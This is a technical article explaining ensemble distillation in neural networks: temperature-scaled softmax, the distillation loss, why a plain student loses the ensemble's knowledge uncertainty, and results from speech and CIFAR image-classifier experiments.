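# Distilling an ensemble into a single network and what is lost

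## Ensembles, distillation and the disagreement that averaging removes

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of separately trained models, called members, whose predictions are averaged into one. Ensembles of neural networks usually make fewer mistakes than a single network of the same design, and their confidence tends to match more closely how often they are right. Their members also often disagree on inputs unlike the training data, which is a sign that the answer may be unreliable. The drawback is the extra computation, since every member has to run for each prediction.

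Distillation is a common way to avoid running every network in an ensemble for each prediction. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which can be an ensemble or a single larger model. Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed ensembles into single models in 2006, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the technique its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The student can keep much of an ensemble's accuracy, but how much of the calibration and the warning signal it keeps depends on what it learns to copy. In the simplest and most widely used version, it copies the average of the networks' outputs, which doesn't show how far apart those outputs were.

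### From scores to an averaged prediction

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of class i and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. At T = 1, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 4, the same scores give much flatter probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the network's top choice. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature always raises the entropy of a classifier's output, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is.

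To build an ensemble, one trains several such networks so that they differ. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave every member the same architecture and the full training set, and found that varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples was enough. Training then settles into a different solution each time. Giving each member its own random resample of the data, as is standard with decision trees, made their results worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They recommended five members. The method has barely changed since, and *probly* (2026), a recent benchmark of uncertainty methods, uses it with ten.

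For an input x and M members, the ensemble's prediction is the plain mean of the members' probabilities:

p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x)

Part of an ensemble's benefit follows from the arithmetic of averaging. Suppose one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. A standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.105 for the first member and 1.204 for the second, or 0.655 on average. The averaged probability, 0.6, has a penalty of 0.511. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) traces this to Jensen's inequality. Because the penalty is a convex function, the penalty of the average can never exceed the average of the penalties, and the gap grows as the members' predictions diverge. The ensemble can still do much worse than its best member, as it does here, but nobody knows beforehand which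 member will be best on a given input.

Disagreement among ensemble members is usually thought to signal unfamiliar inputs because the members have all fitted the same training examples, and so must roughly agree on similar inputs, but little constrains them far from those examples. Abe and colleagues tested this on ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Disagreement did rise on test images from other sources. But among inputs on which the individual members were equally unsure, it was nearly the same for ordinary and shifted images. A single larger network could also match the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. This is encouraging for distillation because it suggests that one network can in principle behave as an ensemble does. However, the shifted images still showed the classes the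 networks had learned, so the finding is weaker evidence about wholly unfamiliar inputs. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty.

*Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) notes that the hardware an ensemble needs at prediction time grows in proportion to its number of members. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) reports timings for a 7-billion-parameter language model that classified each text several times under differently worded prompts. Across four datasets, this teacher took 11 to 36 times as long as a student that ran once. In the slowest case, it took 9,852 seconds and the student took 268. Training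 an ensemble also multiplies the computation, but training happens only once and the members can train in parallel.

### The plain distillation loss

Distillation starts from a collection of inputs called the transfer set. The teacher runs on each input, and its averaged probabilities become a soft label, which is a full distribution over the classes. Ordinary training instead uses a hard label, which gives only the correct class. Because the teacher supplies the targets, the transfer set needs no human labels. It can be the original training data, unlabelled examples or synthetic inputs. Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) observe in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* that this choice controls where the student's predictions will be accurate.

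Plain ensemble distillation adjusts the student's weights to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the ensemble's average to the student's own output q, averaged over the transfer set:

loss = average over x of KL( p̄(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It weights each class by the teacher's probability, which is a problem when the teacher is very confident. For example, Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 the probabilities are reversed. These ratios show which 2s resemble which other digits, but the probabilities are too small to have much effect on the loss. To address this, Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both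 teacher and student during training, then set the student's temperature back to 1 afterwards.

Where correct labels exist, a second term can pull the student towards them. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the combined loss with a weight α between the two parts:

loss = α · [ −log q(correct class) ] + (1 − α) · T² · [ −Σ_y p̄_T(y) log q_T(y) ]

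The subscript T marks probabilities at the raised temperature. The second bracket is a cross-entropy, which exceeds the KL divergence by the entropy of the target. That entropy does not depend on the student, so minimising either quantity gives the same student. With α = 0 and T = 1, the formula reduces to the plain loss.

The factor T² keeps the soft-label term in balance with the hard-label term at high temperatures. Without it, the soft-label term's gradient, which determines how training changes each score, is (q_i − p_i)/T with respect to the student's score z_i, where q_i and p_i are the student's and teacher's probabilities. At high temperatures, and with both sets of scores centred on zero, this approaches (z_i − v_i)/(N·T²), where v_i is the teacher's score and N is the number of classes. The gradient therefore shrinks as 1/T², and the factor cancels this. The same expression shows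 that a high temperature trains the student to match the teacher's raw score on every class equally, including classes to which the teacher gave negligible probability. Small students may lack the capacity to do this. When Hinton and colleagues distilled a single large digit classifier, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

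The temperature formula needs one set of scores, but an ensemble has several. Stanton and colleagues use the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as the teacher's scores. This is valid because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, applying a temperature to log-probabilities gives exactly the same result as applying it to the original scores. The order of averaging and softening still matters. If two members output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), averaging first and then applying a temperature of 2 gives the first class a probability of 0.631, whereas softening each member first and then averaging gives it 0.704.

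### Total, data and knowledge uncertainty

Describing what the average discards takes a measure of disagreement, and the common one builds on entropy, H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y). Entropy is zero for a prediction that puts everything on one class and reaches log C when C classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In the terms that Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, use, each input has three uncertainties:

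- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction
- data uncertainty = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), the average entropy of the members' own predictions
- knowledge uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

Data uncertainty reflects noise or overlap between classes and is present in each member's own predictions. Knowledge uncertainty measures how far the members disagree. It is zero when they all give the same distribution and positive otherwise. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of members, whichever is smaller. Much of the literature calls data uncertainty aleatoric and knowledge uncertainty epistemic.

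Consider two ensembles of two members each, on a problem with two classes.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

In the first row, both members give the two classes equal probability, as they might for a photograph too blurred to tell a cat from a dog. In the second row, each member is almost certain of a different class, so at least one of them has learned something wrong about inputs of this sort. Malinin and colleagues mention active learning, in which a system picks the examples that people should label, as a use for this distinction. New labels are useful where knowledge uncertainty is high, but largely wasted where the classes overlap.

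The student's target is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows at every temperature, so a perfect student outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both. This output reproduces the ensemble's total uncertainty, which is still useful because it tends to be high on strange inputs as well as ambiguous ones, but it doesn't show which kind of input the student was given. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) compared how well several kinds of student reproduced an ensemble's knowledge uncertainty, and had to list plain distillation as "N/A" in every row.

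How serious that loss is depends on how much one trusts the measure. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question whether these entropies properly capture aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum of the two at all. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as noise or as ignorance depending on the choice of model.

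Small ensembles also have a purely numerical problem. If five members choose between two classes and every member is completely certain, the votes can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so knowledge uncertainty can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. Any value in between requires some member to be less than certain, which adds data uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues find that for very confident members this constraint forces data uncertainty above knowledge uncertainty. They trained ensembles of increasingly large image classifiers, with three classes held back to serve as unfamiliar inputs. Knowledge uncertainty fell to about 20% of the total in the largest networks, and data uncertainty was often better at detecting the held-back classes. Adding members eased the constraint. Knowledge uncertainty is worth preserving, but a student that lacks it is not necessarily worse at detecting unfamiliar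 inputs, and only an experiment can show whether it is.

### Why training on every member separately changes nothing

An obvious repair would be to skip the averaging and show the student each member's prediction in turn. The student would then see (0.99, 0.01) at one step and (0.01, 0.99) at another, and might pick up the conflict. It does not, and a short derivation explains why. Start from the average divergence between the members and the student:

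(1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ q) = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log p_m(y) − (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log q(y)

The first term on the right is minus the data uncertainty. In the second, log q(y) is the same for every member, so the sum over members acts only on p_m(y) and turns it into p̄(y). What remains, −Σ_y p̄(y) log q(y), is the cross-entropy between the average and the student, which equals H(p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q). Since H(p̄) is the total uncertainty, the pieces combine to

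(1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ q) = KL(p̄ ‖ q) + knowledge uncertainty

Only the first term on the right depends on the student. Knowledge uncertainty adds a fixed amount to the loss on each input, so it contributes nothing to the student's gradient.

The two ensembles in the table illustrate this. A student that outputs (0.5, 0.5) has an average divergence of 0 from the members of the first ensemble and 0.637 from those of the second. If its output changes to (0.6, 0.4), the divergences rise to 0.020 and 0.658. The increase is 0.020 in both cases, so both ensembles give the student the same gradient.

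Korattikara and colleagues used this equivalence to avoid storing the whole ensemble. Their student learned from one sampled network at a time and still converged towards the average. Nemani and colleagues fitted a student to every teacher sample and derived a loss that contains only the mean. The identity is also used outside distillation. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) takes the left-hand side as its measure of uncertainty for a system that must rely on one fixed model. This equals the members' disagreement plus the error of using that model in place of their average.

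More data, a larger student or longer training cannot get around this, because a student that outputs one distribution per input cannot represent the spread of the members' predictions. To keep that spread, the student needs a richer output, such as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over probability vectors) or a separate prediction for each member.

### Measuring what the student keeps

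Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's top class is correct. A correct answer counts the same whether the model gave it a high probability or one only slightly above those of the other classes.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the penalty from the earlier example, averaged over a test set; lower is better. The penalty is 0.69 nats when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats when it gives 0.01, so NLL penalizes confident errors heavily. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model's expected score is best when its predicted probabilities match the true ones.

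Calibration concerns only whether confidence matches results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps weighted by bin size. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 540 of them are right, while the other 400 have a confidence of 0.60 and 240 are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that gives every picture in an even mix of cats and dogs a 50% chance of being a cat is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two apart.

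Guo and colleagues also found that choosing a single temperature after training, using held-out labelled examples, removes much of a network's miscalibration without changing its accuracy. This use of temperature is separate from its use in distillation. It also provides a baseline for any calibration gain a student inherits, because a single network can often get a similar gain by adjusting one number.

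Out-of-distribution detection uses an uncertainty score to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains that chance therefore gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. If two unfamiliar inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three familiar ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairings, for an AUROC of 83%. An ensemble can use total or knowledge uncertainty as the score, but a plain student can use only total uncertainty.

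All of these compare a model with the truth. Fidelity instead measures how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's on the same inputs. A student can be as accurate as its teacher while making different mistakes.

The share of the gain retained puts results from different experiments on one scale:

share = (student − single model) / (ensemble − single model)

The single model here is a network with the student's architecture, trained on hard labels. In the speech recogniser of Hinton and colleagues, a single network classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten reached 61.1% and the distilled student 60.8%. The student therefore gained 1.9 points over the single network, or 86% of the ensemble's 2.2-point gain, though rounding in the published figures alone would allow anything from 82% to 91%. This share means very little when an ensemble barely improves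 on a single model. The word error rates, for example, were 10.9%, 10.7% and 10.7%, nominally a share of 100%, but the same rounding allows anything from 50% to 200%.

The share of the gain that the student keeps can also differ between measures within one experiment. Korattikara and colleagues distilled a digit classifier from a teacher made of networks sampled during one deliberately noisy training run, rather than trained separately. The error rate was 1.536% for an ordinary network, 1.271% for the teacher and 1.307% for the student, so the student again kept 86% of the gain. The negative log-likelihoods were 0.0613, 0.0419 and 0.0502 respectively, so on that measure the student kept only 57%.

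## Early compression of ensembles, from 2006 classifiers to Google's 2015 speech recogniser

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models into single models, whereas ensembles today commonly have five or ten members. Two years earlier, *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, by Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, had described one way to build such large ensembles. They trained thousands of models with different learning algorithms and settings, then repeatedly added the model that most improved the ensemble's performance. Ensembles of this size were impractical for many applications that could have used their accuracy. Bucila and colleagues mention companies such as Google with very many inputs to process, handheld organisers with little storage, and hearing aids with little computing power.

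They ran the ensemble on a large collection of unlabelled inputs, recorded its scores, and trained one small neural network to reproduce them. The small network never saw the original labels. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, recall that these networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Stanton and colleagues describe a single shallow network that matched or outperformed its teacher. However, *Lossless (and Lossy) Compression of Random Forests* (2018) calls the approach lossy and irreversible, because the network's predictions can differ notably from the ensemble's and nobody can reconstruct the ensemble from the network.

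### Why the student needed extra inputs

A labelled training set is usually too small to teach a student everything a large ensemble has learned. The ensemble can label extra inputs using only computation, and a student trained on enough of them has little opportunity to overfit. Ba and Caruana add that the teacher's own training examples are poorly suited to training the student, because the teacher has probably overfitted them and its outputs on them are a misleading guide to its behaviour on new inputs.

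Fresh inputs from the same source would be ideal, but often none are left once the teacher has been trained (Liu, 2018). The 2006 team therefore also generated synthetic inputs with a procedure called MUNGE, described in *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015).

Ba and Caruana trained students with a single large nonlinear hidden layer to imitate ensembles of deep convolutional networks. They had no unlabelled recordings for TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech labelled sound by sound, so they reused the 1.1 million training examples without their labels. For CIFAR-10, they could add a million similar photographs to the 50,000 in the training set. The table compares each student with a network of about the same design and size that they trained on hard labels.

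| Task and student | Error with hard labels | Student's error | Ensemble's error | Share of the gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, 8,000 hidden units | 23.1% | 21.6% | 18.5% | 33% |
| TIMIT, 400,000 hidden units | 23.6% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, 30,000 hidden units | 21.8% | 14.2% | 11.0% | 70% |

Ba and Caruana attribute the remaining gap on TIMIT to a lack of unlabelled speech. That is plausible, but they had no way to check it. The two TIMIT rows show that the student's size also mattered a great deal. The shares also overstate the contribution of ensembling, because most of each teacher's advantage over a shallow network came from its deep convolutional members. A second CIFAR-10 student gives a cleaner comparison. It learned from a single convolutional network with an error of 12.0% and reached 15.1%. Replacing that teacher with the ensemble of four lowered the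 teacher's error by 1.0 point and the student's by 0.9, so the student gained nearly all of the benefit of using several networks.

### Raw scores as targets

Ba and Caruana trained their students on raw scores instead of probabilities, and Hinton and colleagues describe the 2006 work as doing the same. The student minimises the squared difference between its scores and the teacher's. If the teacher gives three classes scores of 10, 20 and 30, the softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. A student trained on those probabilities would learn mainly about the third class and little about how the other two compare. With raw scores, an error of one unit adds the same amount to the loss for every class.

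With an ensemble, this choice also changes the target. Ba and Caruana averaged the members' scores, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If two members output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), the ordinary average gives the first class 0.745, while averaging the scores gives it 0.909. Averaging scores gives the more confident member more influence, so the student learns a more confident answer. Hinton and colleagues allow either kind of average.

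### What a higher temperature changes

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean kept probabilities as the targets but raised the temperature until the small ones became large enough to matter. Their slides on the work, *Dark knowledge*, use a picture of a dog as an example. The ensemble gives it a probability of 0.9 of being a dog, 0.1 of being a cat, one in a million of being a cow and one in a billion of being a car. At a temperature of 5, these probabilities become 0.58, 0.37, 0.037 and 0.009.

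Temperature has a large effect on training. If a student has everything right except that it has swapped the cow and the car, the gradient on its cow score at a temperature of 1 is about one millionth, so training would hardly correct the mistake. At a temperature of 5, with the loss multiplied by T², the gradient is 0.14, about 140,000 times as strong.

The factor T² offsets the weakening of the soft-label gradient, so it also allows a fair comparison between temperatures. Without it, raising the temperature from 2 to 10 would also cut the influence of the soft labels relative to the hard labels by a factor of up to about 25, and an experimenter could not tell which change had affected the result. *Ensemble-Guided Distillation for Compact and Robust Acoustic Scene Classification on Edge Devices* (2025) applies the same loss, including T², to an ensemble of audio classifiers.

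At very high temperatures, matching softened probabilities amounts to matching raw scores, provided that each network's scores average zero on every input. Hinton and colleagues therefore concluded that the older method of matching raw scores was a special case of theirs.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, later found that this condition roughly holds for teachers but fails for students trained at high temperatures. Without it, the gradient on the student's score for class k, with T² included, approaches

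(1/N)(z_k − v_k) − (1/N²) Σ_j (z_j − v_j)

where z and v are the student's and teacher's scores and N is the number of classes. The second term removes any difference that is the same for all classes. If the teacher's scores are 10, 20 and 30 and the student's are −10, 0 and 10, every score is off by 20, yet the gradient is zero. Matching the raw scores directly would penalise the student heavily. Both sets of scores give identical probabilities, so the student's predictions do not suffer.

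In practice, the correction made little difference. Kim and colleagues distilled a single image classifier into five students and tried temperatures from 1 upwards. Matching raw scores directly equalled or beat the best temperature every time, but by at most about 0.3 points of accuracy. The temperature mattered more for their smallest student, whose accuracy rose from 72.9% at a temperature of 1 to 75.2% at 20. Even that student was much larger than the digit classifier of Hinton and colleagues, which had 30 units per layer and did best at moderate temperatures. The difference suggests that copying every score helps only a student with enough capacity to do it.

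### Ten acoustic models in one

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model behind Android's voice search. An acoustic model is the part of a speech recogniser that identifies the sounds in a recording. Every 10 milliseconds, this model assigned probabilities to 14,000 classes, each a small piece of a speech sound in a particular context. A separate program, the decoder, combined those probabilities with a model of likely word sequences to produce a transcript. The network had eight hidden layers and about 85 million parameters, and it learned from about 2,000 hours of spoken English, or 700 million training examples.

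The team trained ten such networks, varying only the random starting weights. Giving each network different data as well made no significant difference. They then trained a student network, the same size as one of the ten, on the ensemble's soft labels and on the correct labels, giving the correct labels a relative weight of 0.5. They tried temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 10.

| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
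|---|---|---|
| One network, hard labels | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Student | 60.8% | 10.7% |

Frame accuracy is the share of 10-millisecond steps that the model classifies correctly. The student kept about 86% of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of the computation per prediction.

The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, which are the mistakes a user of voice search would notice. The ensemble lowered it only from 10.9% to 10.7%, or about 46 fewer mistakes out of roughly 2,500 on a test set of 23,000 words. If errors were independent, chance would shift each rate by about 0.2 points between test sets of this size, although comparing systems on the same recordings is less noisy. Hinton and colleagues attributed the small gain to the networks being trained to classify frames rather than to get words right.

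Later work on speech had more mixed results. In *Distilling Knowledge from Ensembles of Acoustic Models* (2020), the teachers differed in size, type and training settings, so some were better than others. Students trained on a plain average of the teachers' outputs had slightly higher error than the original model in all four reported comparisons, for example 10.86% against 10.61%. Choosing or weighting the teachers by their error rates reduced the 10.86% to about 10.1%. Hinton and colleagues had avoided this problem by using ten equally good networks, for which a plain average is a sensible target.

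Distillation also did not make the ensemble faster to train. One network had taken about six months to train on an internal Google collection of 100 million images, and the team judged that a full ensemble would take years. They instead added 61 smaller specialist networks to the existing one, which raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. Each specialist was trained on a group of easily confused classes. The team had not yet shown that they could distil the specialists into a single network.

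### Soft labels with 3% of the speech data

In another test, Hinton and colleagues trained the same 85-million-parameter network on only 3% of the speech data, about 20 million examples. With hard labels, the network overfitted. Its accuracy on new frames peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply, so they had to stop training early. With soft labels, it settled at 57.0% without early stopping, which closed about 87% of the gap between 44.5% and the 58.9% reached by a network trained on all the data.

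The teacher in this test was a single network trained on the full data set, not the ensemble, and according to the slides the student also trained on hard labels. The result is therefore evidence about soft labels in general. It also doesn't show that 3% of the data is enough to build a speech recogniser, because the teacher had learned from all 700 million examples and passed on some of what it had learned from the other 97%. Later work on image classifiers examined why soft labels carry so much more information than hard ones.

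### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreement

Hinton and colleagues came closest to testing unfamiliar inputs in an experiment on handwritten digits. They removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student never saw one during training. It still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. Most of its errors came from a built-in score for "3" that was too low, and after they raised that score by a fixed amount, it got 98.6% of the test 3s right. They chose that amount using the test set, so the second figure is somewhat inflated.

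The student had not trained on the digit 3, but its teacher had trained on thousands of them, so the teacher's soft labels could indicate which other digits looked a little like a 3. Neither the 2006 team nor Hinton and colleagues measured how a student responds to inputs that are unfamiliar to the teacher as well. The loss gives little reason to expect the student to match its teacher on such inputs, since, as Papamakarios explains, it rewards agreement only where the transfer set has inputs.

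Neither group measured disagreement among the ensemble members. The ten acoustic models must have disagreed on some frames, since averaging identical predictions could not have raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. But the student learned only from the average, and the published results cover only how often each system was right, so they don't show whether the student's confidence was as reliable as the ensemble's, or whether it was lower on the frames where the ten models had disagreed.

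## Image classifiers on CIFAR and why soft labels teach what hard labels do not

In Google's speech recogniser, the student outperformed a network of the same size trained on hard labels, so size cannot explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, ask why a network can reach the higher accuracy by copying an ensemble but not by learning from the correct labels. This is harder to explain for image classifiers, because the individual networks already classify nearly every training image correctly and the student trains on no new images.

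### Ten networks on CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and Li experimented on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. They used residual networks (ResNets), which have shortcut connections around their layers. In the name ResNet-28-10, 28 is the number of layers and 10 is the factor by which the layers are widened. For each design, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They then trained a student of the same design to match both the average output of the ten and the correct labels. They also tried self-distillation, in which a network learns from a single teacher of its own design.

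| Design | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled network | Student's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 56% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 40% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 83.6% | 72% |

Three further designs kept 50%, 80% and 84% of their ensemble's gain. Across all the designs, the three that were widened tenfold kept at least 72% and the narrower ones at most 56%, which fits the earlier evidence that a student needs enough capacity to copy its teacher. The wide designs also had less to copy, since their ensembles beat a single network by about 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 to 5.2 for the narrow ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained each student ten times, the average accuracy was within 0.2 points of the figure in the table, so the shares do not depend on one lucky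 run.

A single teacher produced most of the improvement. The ensemble's student beat the self-distilled network by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25 points in the three rows, so between 66% and 89% of the student's advantage over an ordinary network did not require an ensemble. The shares in the last column therefore include a good deal of improvement that any soft labels would have produced.

If ten equally accurate networks are more accurate together, they must have learned different things. Allen-Zhu and Li found evidence against the common explanation that averaging cancels the bad luck of individual training runs. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The convexity of the loss doesn't explain the gain in accuracy either. As they point out, averaging networks with random weights also lowers the loss, but the predictions remain random.

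### A four-feature example

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that most images contain several clues, any one of which is enough to classify them. A network can recognise a car from its wheels, headlights or windows, but a photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels. They call this kind of data multi-view.

Their simplest example has two classes and four features. Features v₁ and v₂ indicate class 1, and v₃ and v₄ indicate class 2. The images of class 1 come in three kinds:

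| Share of class 1 | Weight of v₁ | Weight of v₂ | Weight of either v₃ or v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Class 2 follows the same pattern with the classes swapped. The small weight in the last column represents a weak feature of the wrong class, such as a headlight that looks slightly like a cat's eye.

A network trained on hard labels quickly learns one feature for each class, say v₁ for one class and v₃ for another. That is enough to classify 90% of the training images: all those with both features of their class, and half of those with only one. Learning then slows because the loss gradient on the correct class's score is q − 1, where q is the probability the network gives that class. The gradient is −0.5 when q is 0.5 but only −0.001 when q is 0.999. The network could have learned v₂ from images that contain both v₁ and v₂, but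 it already classifies them confidently from v₁, so they hardly affect its weights. Only the images with v₂ alone still produce a strong gradient, and there are too few of them for the network to learn v₂, so it memorises their noise instead. Training accuracy reaches 100%, while test accuracy stays at about 90%.

A network trained from another seed may learn v₂ instead of v₁. In the example the two are equally likely, so the chance that ten networks all learn the same feature for a given class is 1 in 512. Their average almost certainly responds to all four features.

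Suppose an image of class 1 contains v₁, v₂ and a trace of v₄. Up to a common scale, the ensemble's scores for the two classes are (2, 0.1). A student that has learned only v₁ and v₃ gives (2, 0), because it does not respond to v₄. The student already predicts class 1, so the hard label does not correct it. Measured against the soft label, its score for class 2 is 0.1 too low, and only v₄ can account for the difference. To remove the error, the student has to learn v₄, a feature of class 2, from an image of class 1. Traces of v₄ occur throughout class 1, so it has plenty of examples. It learns v₂ in the same way, from traces in images of class 2.

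This correction also depends on the temperature, because training usually makes scores much larger. If they were ten times as large, then at a temperature of 1 the ensemble would give class 2 a probability of about six in a billion, and the student about two in a billion. At a temperature of 10, those probabilities would be 0.130 and 0.119.

In the same example, about half the members recognise the feature in an image with v₂ alone and half do not, so knowledge uncertainty is high. A student that has learned both v₁ and v₂ classifies the image confidently and correctly, so losing the signal of disagreement does no harm on this image. The example gives no reason to expect a useful warning from the student on an image with none of the four features. Allen-Zhu and Li compared only accuracy, so their experiments do not show how well calibration survived.

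### What the theorems prove

The general version has k classes with two features each, and divides every image into patches. A fraction μ of the images are single-view, meaning one of their class's two features is nearly absent. In the four-feature example, μ is 0.2. Allen-Zhu and Li prove the following bounds on test error, which hold with high probability when k is large enough. Training accuracy is perfect in every case.

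| Model | Test error | Error if μ were 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ | about 10% |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ | at most 0.02% |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ | at most 0.02% |
| Self-distilled network | at most 0.26μ | at most 5.2% |

The proofs cover a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU activation, trained by gradient descent on multi-view data. The number of ensemble members needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of k. Distillation uses a high temperature and caps large scores for both the student and the teacher, which simplifies the analysis.

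On this account, self-distillation helps because the teacher and the student start from different seeds. On its own, each network learns one of the two features of each class, and the two networks learn the same one for about half the classes. For the rest, distillation teaches the student the teacher's feature as well as its own. The student therefore learns about three quarters of all features and misclassifies about a quarter of the single-view images instead of half. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as an implicit ensemble of two networks, distilled into one. The proof also assumes that the two features of a class are about equally strong, so that a network has a reasonable chance of learning either one.

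The theorems rank the four models in the same order as the experiments, but the predicted gains differ in size from the measured ones. In theory, the ensemble's student keeps practically all of the ensemble's gain and a self-distilled network keeps about half. On CIFAR-100, the student kept 40% to 84%, and the self-distilled networks in the first table kept 37%, 29% and 64%. Real photographs have many more than two features per class, and a ResNet has many more than two layers, so exact agreement would have been surprising. Still, the theory does not explain why a student with the same architecture as its teachers keeps only part of the gain.

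### Fixed features, joint training and ensembles of students

If distillation works by teaching new features, it should fail for a model that cannot learn any. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with linear models on fixed random features. In most of these, the features came from the gradients of a network with random weights, and training only decided how much each feature counted. One such model, based on a ten-layer ResNet, reached 69.2% on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of ten reached 73.3%, but the distilled student reached only 68.8%. In seven of the nine designs they tried on CIFAR-10, the student did worse than a single model. The comparison slightly favors the single model, which was the best of ten, but the contrast with ordinary networks is clear. Each random network in the ensemble supplies different features, and a student with its own fixed set cannot learn them.

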